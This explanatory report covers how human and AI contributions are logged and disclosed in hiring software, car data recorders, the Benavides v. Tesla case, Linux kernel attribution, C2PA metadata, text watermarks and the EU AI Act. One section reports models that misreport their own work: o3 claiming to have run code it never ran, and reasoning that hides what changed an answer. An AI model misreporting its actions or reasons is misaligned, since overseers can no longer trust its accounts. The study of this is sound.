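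Level 2 lets someone change one step and replay the rest, which the causal estimates in the previous section require. The provider must store how the system generated its random choices, the model's probabilities at each choice, the exact software and hardware, and any outside data as it was when the system read it. It must also declare which tools have real effects, so that a replay doesn't, for example, send a second rejection letter. Engineers can record the source of randomness at no cost if they plan for it, but they cannot add it later. Storing the probabilities is expensive, and Mahale expects providers to resist it. Without the probabilities, the estimates would still be possible but less precise.

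At level 3, the record has to hold up when read by someone looking for faults in it. The provider keeps the logs for as long as it keeps the documentation, and reports cases where its method gave no valid answer. Either one organisation is responsible for the whole trace, or all the organisations involved use a shared identifier and state which part each of them holds.

Level 2 would help the applicant ranked 12th find out what rank the software would have given them if it had read their three years of management experience correctly. The employer could correct that one value and rerun the ranking with everything else unchanged.

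The specification suits software better than people, however. Its step types are model calls, tool calls, retrievals, reading and writing memory, and branches, so none of them covers a recruiter reading a CV. It can record the rejection of the applicant ranked 300th, because a fixed rule turned that rank into a rejection. For the applicant ranked 12th, the employer would have to add something like entries 4 to 7 of the table. Mahale derived the specification from what his calculations need, and no provider has tried to follow it.

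### Cars that record who was driving

Rules for automated vehicles demand a much simpler record, and it answers "human or machine?" directly. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on certain roads while the driver stays ready to take over. Each car must have a data storage system that logs at least the following events:

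- the driver activates the system, or deactivates it with a switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, for example that the driver is unavailable or that something has failed;
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver has not responded;
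- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry contains the event, the reason for it if there is one, the date, the time to within one second, and the software version. A car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres in a second, so the regulation also requires entries with the same time stamp to show their order. The data must survive a serious crash. The regulation leaves the question of who may see the data to national law. It sets no retention period, but a note recommends room for 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

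Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act fills in some of what the UN regulation leaves open.

| Rule | Events stored | How long | Who can obtain the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Those listed above | National law decides | National law decides |
| Section 63a, Germany | Position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs | Deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident | Traffic enforcement authorities, and third parties who need the data for a legal claim |
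| EU AI Act, hiring software | The provider decides, within the three purposes | At least six months | Competent authorities |

Section 63a of the German act requires the keeper of a vehicle to arrange for its data to go to a third party who needs it to pursue, settle or defend a claim, if the vehicle was involved in an accident that killed or injured someone or damaged property. An injured pedestrian therefore has a way to get the record, while the AI Act's logging rules give a rejected job applicant no equivalent. The AI Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, whereas the German act normally allows the data to be kept for at most six months.

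A control record can settle a dispute over who was in control. In June 2026 a family in Katy, Texas, sued both Tesla and the driver of a Tesla that had crashed into their home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The finding establishes that the car was responding to the driver, but it does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

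Neither UN Regulation 157 nor section 63a covers Autopilot, because its driver must supervise it at all times. After an Autopilot crash, injured people depend on whatever the manufacturer chose to record.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and looked away from the road to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked truck. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

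Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site that is strongly critical of Tesla over this case, reports that the car combined sensor video, messages between its components and event-recorder data into one file and uploaded it to the company within about three minutes. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was normal practice.

Kushner (2026), in *Paint It Black*, describes a police investigator's attempt to get data from a Tesla after a crash. Tesla stored the data in a format that only it could decode, so the investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the file was corrupted. Tesla gave him a phone log and one video, and he closed the case more than a year after the crash without the main record.

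The victims' side sued Tesla and from May 2023 asked for the same data. Tesla replied that it had never received the full file. It later explained that it had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, and found neither. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the file within minutes on a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it.

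The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it, and asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial. Tesla called its failure to hand over the file an honest mistake or, at worst, negligence. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had held the data all along, but did not find enough evidence that it had withheld them wilfully. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data.

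At the trial, both sides relied on the recovered record. In a video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the same images proved that an attentive driver could have reacted in time. Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden the part of Autopilot that controls speed by pressing the accelerator. If so, Autopilot was steering while McGee set the speed, and a log with one entry for "Autopilot on" would not have shown that.

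In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla then sought a new trial, arguing among other things that the court should not have admitted the evidence about the missing data, which it said had misled the jury (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

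Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury had no legal basis for punishing Tesla after finding the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

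A law like section 63a would have helped the victims only a little. It would have required McGee, as the car's keeper, to arrange the release of data about who was in control. But the most important data at the trial were about what the car had detected, and Tesla held those.

### Where records fall short

In Benavides one company held the decisive file, but the records of many joint decisions are split among several companies. The provider of the hiring software may have the scoring log, the employer the recruiter's entries, and another company the model that wrote the summaries. The AI Act only obliges each company to keep the logs under its own control, so all of them could comply and still leave nobody able to reconstruct the decision. A shared identifier, such as the applicant's number in every log, would let someone join the parts. Mahale notes that a provider cannot arrange this alone,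 so the employer would need to write it into its contracts.

Even complete records are weak evidence of human attention. Entry 4 shows that the rank was on the screen, and entry 5 shows that the CV was open for 75 seconds before the decision, but the recruiter may have spent that time reading it closely or answering a phone call. Similarly, Tesla's data showed that the car issued a last alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, but no log could show whether McGee noticed it. A written reason helps, although the recruiter may compose it after deciding. A view that the recruiter records before the rank appears is better evidence.

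More detail also means closer monitoring of the people who work with the software. With entries 4 to 7, the employer could calculate how many seconds each recruiter spends on each file and use the figures in performance reviews. Recruiters who knew this might leave files open while they did something else, or write reasons that look good in an audit, which would make the log less reliable as evidence for applicants. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring.

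Keeping logs for ten years, as Mahale proposes, would also raise a privacy problem for applicants, because the employer would hold the personal details of hundreds of people it had rejected. EU data protection law restricts keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and Mahale acknowledges that he has not analysed the conflict. Hashes are a partial solution. If the chain contains only a hash of each CV, the employer can delete the CV and the rest of the log can still be verified. The software should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the CV, because otherwise someone could recover a short answer by guessing it and comparing the hashes.

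The employer can also restrict who sees the timing data, replace names with codes such as R7, and delete the click-by-click entries once the appeal period ends. Or it can store very little, as under section 63a. A minimal hiring log would show that software ranked the applicant and that a recruiter opened the file and made the decision. It would spare recruiters most of the surveillance, but the applicant ranked 12th would never learn that the rank was based on a mistake.

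## Whether AI systems should record and disclose their own part

In the hiring example, ordinary software keeps the record of what the AI did. An AI system that can write could also report its own part, by signing its work or describing afterwards what it did. Programmers have the most experience with this, because many coding agents (AI systems that write and change software on a person's instructions) already sign their changes.

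### Credit lines in code

Most programmers keep their work in Git, a system that stores every version of a project. Each saved change, called a commit, has an author, a date and a message explaining the change. The message can end with short lines in a fixed format. "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and an email address, credits a second author, whom the hosting site GitHub displays next to the first. "Assisted-by" credits a tool that helped, without listing it as an author.

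Git does not check whether these lines are true. A programmer can type any name or delete a line before publishing the commit. Removing a line later is harder to hide, because Git links commits and their messages in a hash chain, like the one in the hiring log.

Whether a commit credits an AI tool depends largely on the tool's default setting. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code added a co-author line naming Claude unless the user switched it off. Aider, an open-source tool, added its name in brackets after the programmer's, and users could switch this off too. GitHub's Copilot coding agent published commits under its own name and listed the person who had assigned the task as co-author. Users can remove most of these credits, so a commit without one may still contain AI-written code.

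A credit line also covers the whole commit, whether the AI wrote three lines of it or three thousand. Agent Trace, a draft format that the code-editor company Cursor published in early 2026, instead marks ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also store the name of the model that wrote the lines, a link to the conversation that produced them, and a hash that helps a tool recognise the lines if someone moves them. The format doesn't cover legal ownership or code quality. It records who produced the text, so if a programmer types out a design that the AI suggested, the lines count as human.

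### The Linux kernel's experiment with disclosure

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Its developers tried mandatory disclosure for several months in 2026 and then decided to abandon it.

In September 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still set out the rule's two parts, one on responsibility and one on contribution. Under the first, every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. AI agents must not add this line, and the person who does must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Under the second, a change should have an "Assisted-by" line if an AI tool helped.

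Some of the instructions are for the AI assistant. After fixing a bug, it should add the "Assisted-by" line, state what it could not build or test, and never send anything itself.

The "Assisted-by" line originally named the tool and the model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this. Developers could find the code a model had helped write if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. In July the maintainer Christian Brauner objected that the names were free advertising for AI companies and gave little useful information. According to a reply by Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, agreed that developers should be able to leave the name out, but his reason was that some might be testing unreleased products confidentially.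 The line was shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), which removed the advertising but made the line useless for both of Corbet's purposes.

Only 31 commits in Linux 7.0, released in the spring, carried the line. By version 7.2, in August, about 5% of commits did, according to a count by the news site LWN, reported by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The true share of AI-assisted changes was probably higher. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* points out that the guidelines exempted trivial uses and that nobody enforced the rest. Corbet mentioned at least one maintainer who deleted the lines before accepting changes.

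Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement. He argued in July that many people tried in good faith to follow it but not everyone did, and that the purpose of collecting the information was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered that the solution was to get people to comply (exchange reproduced in a reply by Laurent Pinchart, 2026). Kroah-Hartman already found the lines useful for many of the changes he handled.

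Other developers disagreed about the incentives to disclose. The guidelines allowed maintainers to give AI-assisted work a lower priority or reject it without a detailed review, and one maintainer wrote that he didn't bother with first-time contributors' clean-up work if it "reeks of AI". One developer concluded that the line penalised people who disclosed, so they would stop disclosing. Another replied that concealment is risky too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will be stricter with someone they have caught hiding something. He could not tell which penalty would be greater.

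Several developers wanted the line to describe the AI's role. Konstantin Ryabitsev had set up his coding agent to add a note such as "design, codegen, tests", and said this was easy. Pinchart quotes suggestions ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The kernel project did not adopt the idea.

At a summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to stop requiring the line. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, expected the change to go ahead despite some opposition, and the Linux kernel documentation now appears to have no section on attribution. The maintainers still want to be told how a change was made, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes to reviewers, instead of in the permanent history. This helps the reviewers who receive the email,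 but someone who finds a defect three years later would have to search old emails.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that attacks the decision, makes this complaint and adds a legal one. US copyright does not protect purely AI-generated text, so if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel people wrote, its open-source licence may become unenforceable. Courts have not settled the question. A disclosure covering a whole commit would not have identified the AI's part anyway, though a line-level trace would come closer.

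Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, compared banning AI to banning text editors and said he expects contributors to understand what they are doing, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). He still disclosed AI's part in his own work that month, reporting that Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation of a change under his direction, and that he had run the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. They could find it because they could examine the public code directly, whoever had written it.

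The kernel's decision is a poor guide for hiring or lending, mainly because rejected applicants can't inspect their rejection the way a reviewer inspects code. They have to rely on information about how the employer or lender reached it.

### A two-column account of decisions

In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose a fuller kind of disclosure called a human-AI dialog report. It turns the transcript of a finished collaboration into a short account of who made which decisions. They designed it for research papers, but it would work for any task that a person does in conversation with an AI.

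Before the report is written, the human decides who it is for, whether it should describe the AI's mistakes bluntly or diplomatically, and what must stay private. These choices affect the presentation but are not supposed to change the facts about who contributed what. The report assigns numbers only to messages that have content, and it quotes the human word for word in the original language so that readers can check the report against the transcript.

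The report's "correction ledger" then counts the messages, from either the human or the AI, that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting the result. It leaves out changes of wording or format. For each message that altered the course of the work, called an "inflection point", the report quotes the decisive passage, lists the human's and the AI's contributions in separate columns, and notes what the AI could have done better.

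Suppose a recruiter and an AI assistant had worked out together how to rank the 500 job applications. An invented report might contain these two inflection points:

| Message | Recruiter's words | Human contribution | AI contribution | What the AI could have done better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Fine, use that." | Accepted the criterion | Proposed ranking by years of management experience, which the recruiter had not mentioned | Asked whether the job involves managing anyone |
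| 8 | "Part-time years count in full." | Changed the rule | Had counted part-time years as half without telling the recruiter | Stated the assumption before ranking anyone |

The ledger would show one change in each direction. The third message is a borderline case, because the AI had the idea but the recruiter approved it. For such cases, the method requires the report to state its counting rule and give both possible counts, and the human confirms how to classify them. The recruiter turned down the applicant ranked 12th because others had more management experience. That applicant would learn that an AI had proposed this criterion and that a person had accepted it in three words.

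Eigner and colleagues deliberately give no overall AI share, and they say that the counts describe the transcript and do not measure authorship.

The method is untested in important ways. Its developers ran their checking tools on two short mathematical claims but did not produce a dialog report for them, and they have not examined whether two people applying the rules would reach the same counts. The method is a set of instructions for an AI agent, so an AI drafts the report of what the AI did. The human who approves the report also has an interest in the result, so an applicant would want someone else to be able to compare it with the transcript.

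### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that train models can build in some disclosure from the start. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the model not to mislead the user and to communicate the side effects of its actions. By default, the model should also be open about being an AI when it deals with other people on a user's behalf, for instance by email or phone.

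Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a conscientious professional who is honest about what they did and did not do, how confident they are, and what mistakes they made. It adds that Claude may need to take active steps so that humans can oversee its work, because it works so quickly. It also says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

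In both documents, the model owes its fullest duties to the people who instruct it: the company, businesses that build products on the model, and users. It owes other people less. Under the constitution, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards someone on the other side of a negotiation, but it does not represent their interests.

If an applicant chats with the employer's recruitment assistant and sincerely asks whether it is a person, both documents call for a truthful answer. But if a recruiter asks a model to summarise 50 CVs and then writes the rejection letters alone, the model never communicates with the applicants, and neither document clearly requires it to tell them that it took part. At most, the model has to give the recruiter an accurate account of its own work, and the applicants depend on the recruiter or the employer to pass that on.

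### Logs and a model's own account

A log and a model's account of its work are different kinds of evidence. The program that runs the model writes the log. When the model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, that program carries out the request and can record it, so the model can't leave it out unless it can edit the log. The model writes the account itself, as it writes any other text. The kernel's "Assisted-by" line is an account if the AI assistant added it, whereas a line-level trace that the code editor generates automatically is a log.

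Models sometimes describe actions they never took. In 2025 the research group Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no tool for running code in those tests. It often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop outside the chat. Anyone checking a log of the model's actions would have seen that it ran no code.

An AI system's reasons are much harder to check. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. If the models omitted such influences as often when ranking job applicants, a reader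 of their reasoning would usually not learn what had changed the ranking.

A model can also give a plausible explanation that does not match how it worked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

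Training may make AI systems' reports about their own conduct more reliable. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described an experiment in which a model first answers a request and then writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the score for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is encouraging for broken instructions, which the model could often recognise, but less relevant to influences the model doesn't detect, such as a preference for certain kinds of CV.

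All four studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The difference between actions and reasons is more likely to last, because the surrounding software can observe actions directly. The applicants ranked 12th and 300th mainly need to know about actions, and for these the employer should rely on a log. A model's account helps people find the important moments in a long log and notice choices, such as halving part-time years, that the log may contain but not highlight.

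### Arguments for and against self-disclosure

The main advantage of self-disclosure is that the AI system is present at every step to which it contributes, while people overlook what the AI decided, as nine of the ten trip planners in the CoTrace study found. A summary also takes little effort to produce, as Ryabitsev's experience with his coding agent suggests. But the system has access only to its own side of the process. It can report that it gave the recruiter a summary, but not whether the recruiter then read the CV, asked a colleague or pasted the summary into a different AI system. Its report therefore covers the AI's contribution much better than the human's.

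Users have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. A recruiter may have told the assistant about a colleague's illness or the employer's plans to close an office. The system can usually disclose its role without revealing the conversation, for example by stating that it summarised 50 CVs and did not recommend anyone. The dialog report goes further and lets the human set the level of privacy. That is reasonable for a scientist describing their own research, but it works less well when an applicant is challenging a recruiter's conduct and the recruiter chooses what the applicant may see.

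People accept that politicians deliver speeches written by others and that managers sign letters their assistants drafted. Whether this is a reason not to require disclosure when the writer is an AI depends on what the reader is relying on. The 495 rejected applicants lose almost nothing by not knowing that software wrote the letter, but much more by not knowing that software ranked them. Ye wants disclosure to distinguish between roles, such as editing language and recommending a decision. Disclosing every corrected comma would also make the important disclosures easier to miss.

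Errors in models' accounts are a reason to check those accounts, but not necessarily to do without them. When Eigner and colleagues audit AI-produced research, the auditor, which may be another AI, sees the original claims and the final products but not the reasoning of the system that made them. This keeps the auditor from treating that reasoning as evidence. They acknowledge that an auditor with the same training as that system may share its blind spots, and suggest repeating some audits with a different model or a human reviewer.

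Users can also avoid a system that reports on them. Ye describes research on Chinese newsrooms where journalists kept their use of AI private because colleagues might take it for laziness. If people lose credit for disclosing AI use, Ye expects them to turn to private tools and avoid systems that keep logs. Strict self-disclosure by one company's model would then push some users to a competitor's model that discloses less, and employers and applicants would learn less than before. Ye proposes letting people disclose AI assistance without automatic punishment. An employer can also provide an approved tool and forbid others, although a recruiter could still photograph a CV with a phone and ask a private chatbot about it. A duty on the employer to inform applicants would apply whichever tool the recruiter used, but the employer can disclose only the use it knows about.

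## Rules for marking and labelling AI-generated content

Several governments ask organisations to disclose AI use and also require signs of it in the content itself. Marking embeds a machine-readable signal in text, images, audio or video, while labelling tells people that AI was used. Lawmakers were mainly worried about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), so the rules are poorly suited to hiring decisions. They matter more to people shown or described in the content, such as a woman in a news photograph or a man quoted in an article.

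### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content. The best-known standard for using metadata to record a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

When a camera or program that supports the standard saves a picture, it writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file. The manifest includes a hash of the picture and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature identifies the signer, and the hash reveals any later change. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient", so the file gradually collects a history,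 like the hiring log.

Two parts of the manifest matter for joint work. One is a list of actions, such as created, opened, cropped, colour adjustments, edited and published. The other is the source type, for which C2PA borrows a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. Four of its values are:

- **digital capture**, for a picture that a camera took;
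- **trained algorithmic media**, for something that generative AI made;
- **composite with trained algorithmic media**, for existing material that someone changed or extended with generative AI;
- **composite synthetic**, for a work assembled from several elements, at least one of them AI-generated.

A program can attach a source type to a single action, so the history can show that one edit used AI and the previous one did not. This is much more detailed than a credit line covering a whole commit. Like the hiring log, though, the history can contain false entries, and it does not show who had the idea.

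### Watermarks

Metadata is easy to delete because it is separate from the content. A watermark is a pattern within the content. For example, an image generator can shift pixel values slightly in a way that people can't see but a detector can recognise.

Text has no pixels, so the pattern has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple method. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the previous token and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Someone writing without the key will use green tokens about half the time if the lists are equally long. A detector that has the key counts the green tokens and calculates how surprising the total is:

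**z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)**

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a 200-token text contains about 140 green tokens, compared with about 100 in unmarked text. The score is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7, which about one in 100 million unmarked texts would reach.

If an editor rewrites half of the text, the remaining 100 AI tokens include about 70 green ones and the editor's 100 include about 50, for a total of 120 and a score of 2.8. Roughly one unmarked text in 350 would score as high by chance, so anyone who checks thousands of texts will wrongly accuse some people. The score falls as the editor rewrites more, but it doesn't measure how much they rewrote, because a wholly AI-written text with a weaker watermark can score the same.

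A watermark can also overstate the AI's contribution. If a journalist writes an article and asks a model to polish the wording, the model may regenerate the whole text. The new text can carry a strong watermark even though the reporting and argument are the journalist's.

### One photograph from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a woman arguing with a police officer in a crowd at a demonstration. A newspaper editor crops out the crowd by hand and brightens the picture, then uses an AI tool to remove a second officer standing partly in front of her. The tool fills the gap with an invented wall and sleeve.

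| Stage | What a complete record would contain | How the information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | "Created", with the source type "digital capture", the time and a signature | Many cameras and phones do not sign pictures |
| Editing | "Opened", "cropped", "colour adjustments", then "edited" with the source type "composite with trained algorithmic media", plus a watermark from the AI tool | The editor uses a program that does not support the standard, or exports the picture without its metadata |
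| Upload | The same history, with entries for new sizes and formats | The website or platform deletes metadata when it compresses the file |
| Viewing | A visible label that opens the history | The platform shows no label, or a viewer passes on a screenshot, which has no history |

If the platform deletes the metadata, the watermark may survive. A viewer with the right detector could then learn that a particular company's AI system had processed the picture, but not that it had removed an officer.

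Even with the complete history, the viewer would still have to work out which edits mislead. The crop may mislead people more than the AI edit, because it makes a crowded scene look like a private quarrel, yet no AI label would draw attention to it. If the woman's employer sees the picture and questions her conduct, she needs the original. C2PA helps because an ingredient entry can include a small image of the earlier version.

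### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It contains four duties, two for providers and two for deployers.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2): mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
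| Article 50(3): inform people exposed to a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(4): disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated or manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The EU granted the four extra months for older systems in the same July 2026 amendment that postponed the logging duties. A company that breaches them can be fined as much as €15 million, or 3% of its annual turnover worldwide if that is more (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

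The job applicants gain little from these duties. If a chatbot interviews them, they must be told that they are talking to software. None of the four duties covers a ranking that only the recruiter sees. If a model wrote the rejection letter, the model's provider must mark the text, but the employer does not have to label it, because the letter is private and does not inform the public.

The applicant may also be unable to check the letter for a mark. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) allows providers to restrict their plain-text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

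Article 50(2) also exempts AI from the marking requirement when it helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in, so some joint work need not be marked. The Commission's guidelines give spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing, according to a European Commission press release (2026). Removing a police officer from a photograph clearly goes beyond standard editing, but other cases will be harder to classify, such as when a model rewrites clumsy paragraphs and shifts their emphasis.

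### What the Code of Practice did with mixed work

Providers and deployers can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following the Code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In the first draft, from December 2025, the drafters proposed a common taxonomy with two categories, "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", but they later changed their approach to joint work. The second category covered human-made content that AI had modified. JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* lists some of the draft's examples, including replaced faces and voices, and colour adjustments that change a picture's meaning by altering skin tone.

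The second draft of the code, published in March 2026, "completely removed" the taxonomy to make the rules more flexible, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

The final Code by Bontcheva and colleagues restores the distinction between AI-generated and AI-modified content, but only as an option. Deployers who sign the Code must show the letters "AI" on a deepfake or a covered text. The Code only encourages them to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed, for example a face. Similarly, providers must record in the metadata that content is "AI-generated or manipulated", sign the record and add an invisible watermark, but recording the type of operation, such as "object removal", is voluntary. If the AI system makes several changes, the Code recommends combining them in a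 single marker. This keeps files simple, but it would lose the order of the changes, which C2PA's action list can preserve.

The EU offers three free icons that follow this scheme. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives their meanings:

- The basic "AI" icon is for any case in which AI was involved, and for labels with added text, such as "voices generated with" followed by the icon.
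- "Fully AI-Generated" is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from prompting.
- "Partially AI-Modified" is for existing human-made content that someone partly changed with AI.

The photograph of the woman would get the third icon if removing the officer makes it a deepfake. Viewers would learn that people made the picture and AI then changed part of it, but not which part.

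Neither the "Fully AI-Generated" icon nor the "Partially AI-Modified" icon fits work that an AI starts and a person then changes. Suppose an artist generates a realistic street scene with AI, repaints half of it by hand and adds a photograph of a real politician. The first icon is wrong because the picture contains human-made elements, and the second is wrong because the work did not start as a human one. The artist can use only the basic icon, unless they add an explanation. Many joint texts are made in the same order, with a person editing an AI draft.

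A deployer can always choose the basic icon, even for a picture that fits one of the other two icons. Viewers can't tell from it whether AI invented an entire event or changed one face. In the Commission's user tests, people did better on every measure when the basic icon came with a text label such as "modified".

Copyright may explain why specifying whether AI generated or modified a work stayed optional. PPC Land (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, which says "generated" could imply that a work has no human author and therefore no copyright protection. This gives publishers a reason to prefer "modified". If the choice were mandatory, regulators would have to enforce the distinction, and publishers' descriptions of AI's role would partly reflect their interest in claiming copyright.

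### When a person has reviewed the text

Deployers do not have to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption covers only text, so an editor's approval does not exempt a publisher from labelling a deepfake. Some rules on medical messages contain a similar exemption, which a later section covers.

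The exemption has a sensible defence. Newspaper readers already rely on editors to check agency reports, tips and junior reporters' work, without being told who wrote which sentence. Someone misquoted in an article needs a person who must correct it, which an "AI" label does not provide. Labelling every text made with AI help would also lump together very different kinds of help, which is Ye's complaint about disclosure forms.

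A review counts only if the reviewer checks the substance, and the publisher loses the exemption if AI makes material changes after the reviewer has signed off, according to Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations*. Similarly, according to a practitioner's guide by Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa, quoted by PPC Land, proofreading for style is not enough, and the reviewer needs the expertise to catch factual errors. But media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Those procedures were made for human reporters, whose notes and recordings an editor can ask to see. A model has no notes or recordings, so checking a quotation means going back to the speaker or the source.

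The objection is that readers learn nothing about what the AI did. Suppose two newspapers report on the demonstration. At the first, a reporter interviews people on the street and uses AI to shorten the article. At the second, a model writes the article from a police press release and an editor checks the names and dates. Both publishers accept editorial responsibility, so neither has to label its article. If the newspapers disclosed how they had used AI, readers might well trust the two accounts differently, and the woman in the photograph would know that nobody at the second newspaper had tried to speak to her.

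The exemption also gives readers less than its defenders suggest. The responsible party can be a company, and Article 50 does not require the publisher to name the person who reviewed the text or to tell readers that it is using the exemption. Brachetti-Truskawa advises publishers to record who reviewed the text, when, and why that person was qualified, so that they can defend themselves in a dispute. Article 50 gives readers no right to see this record.

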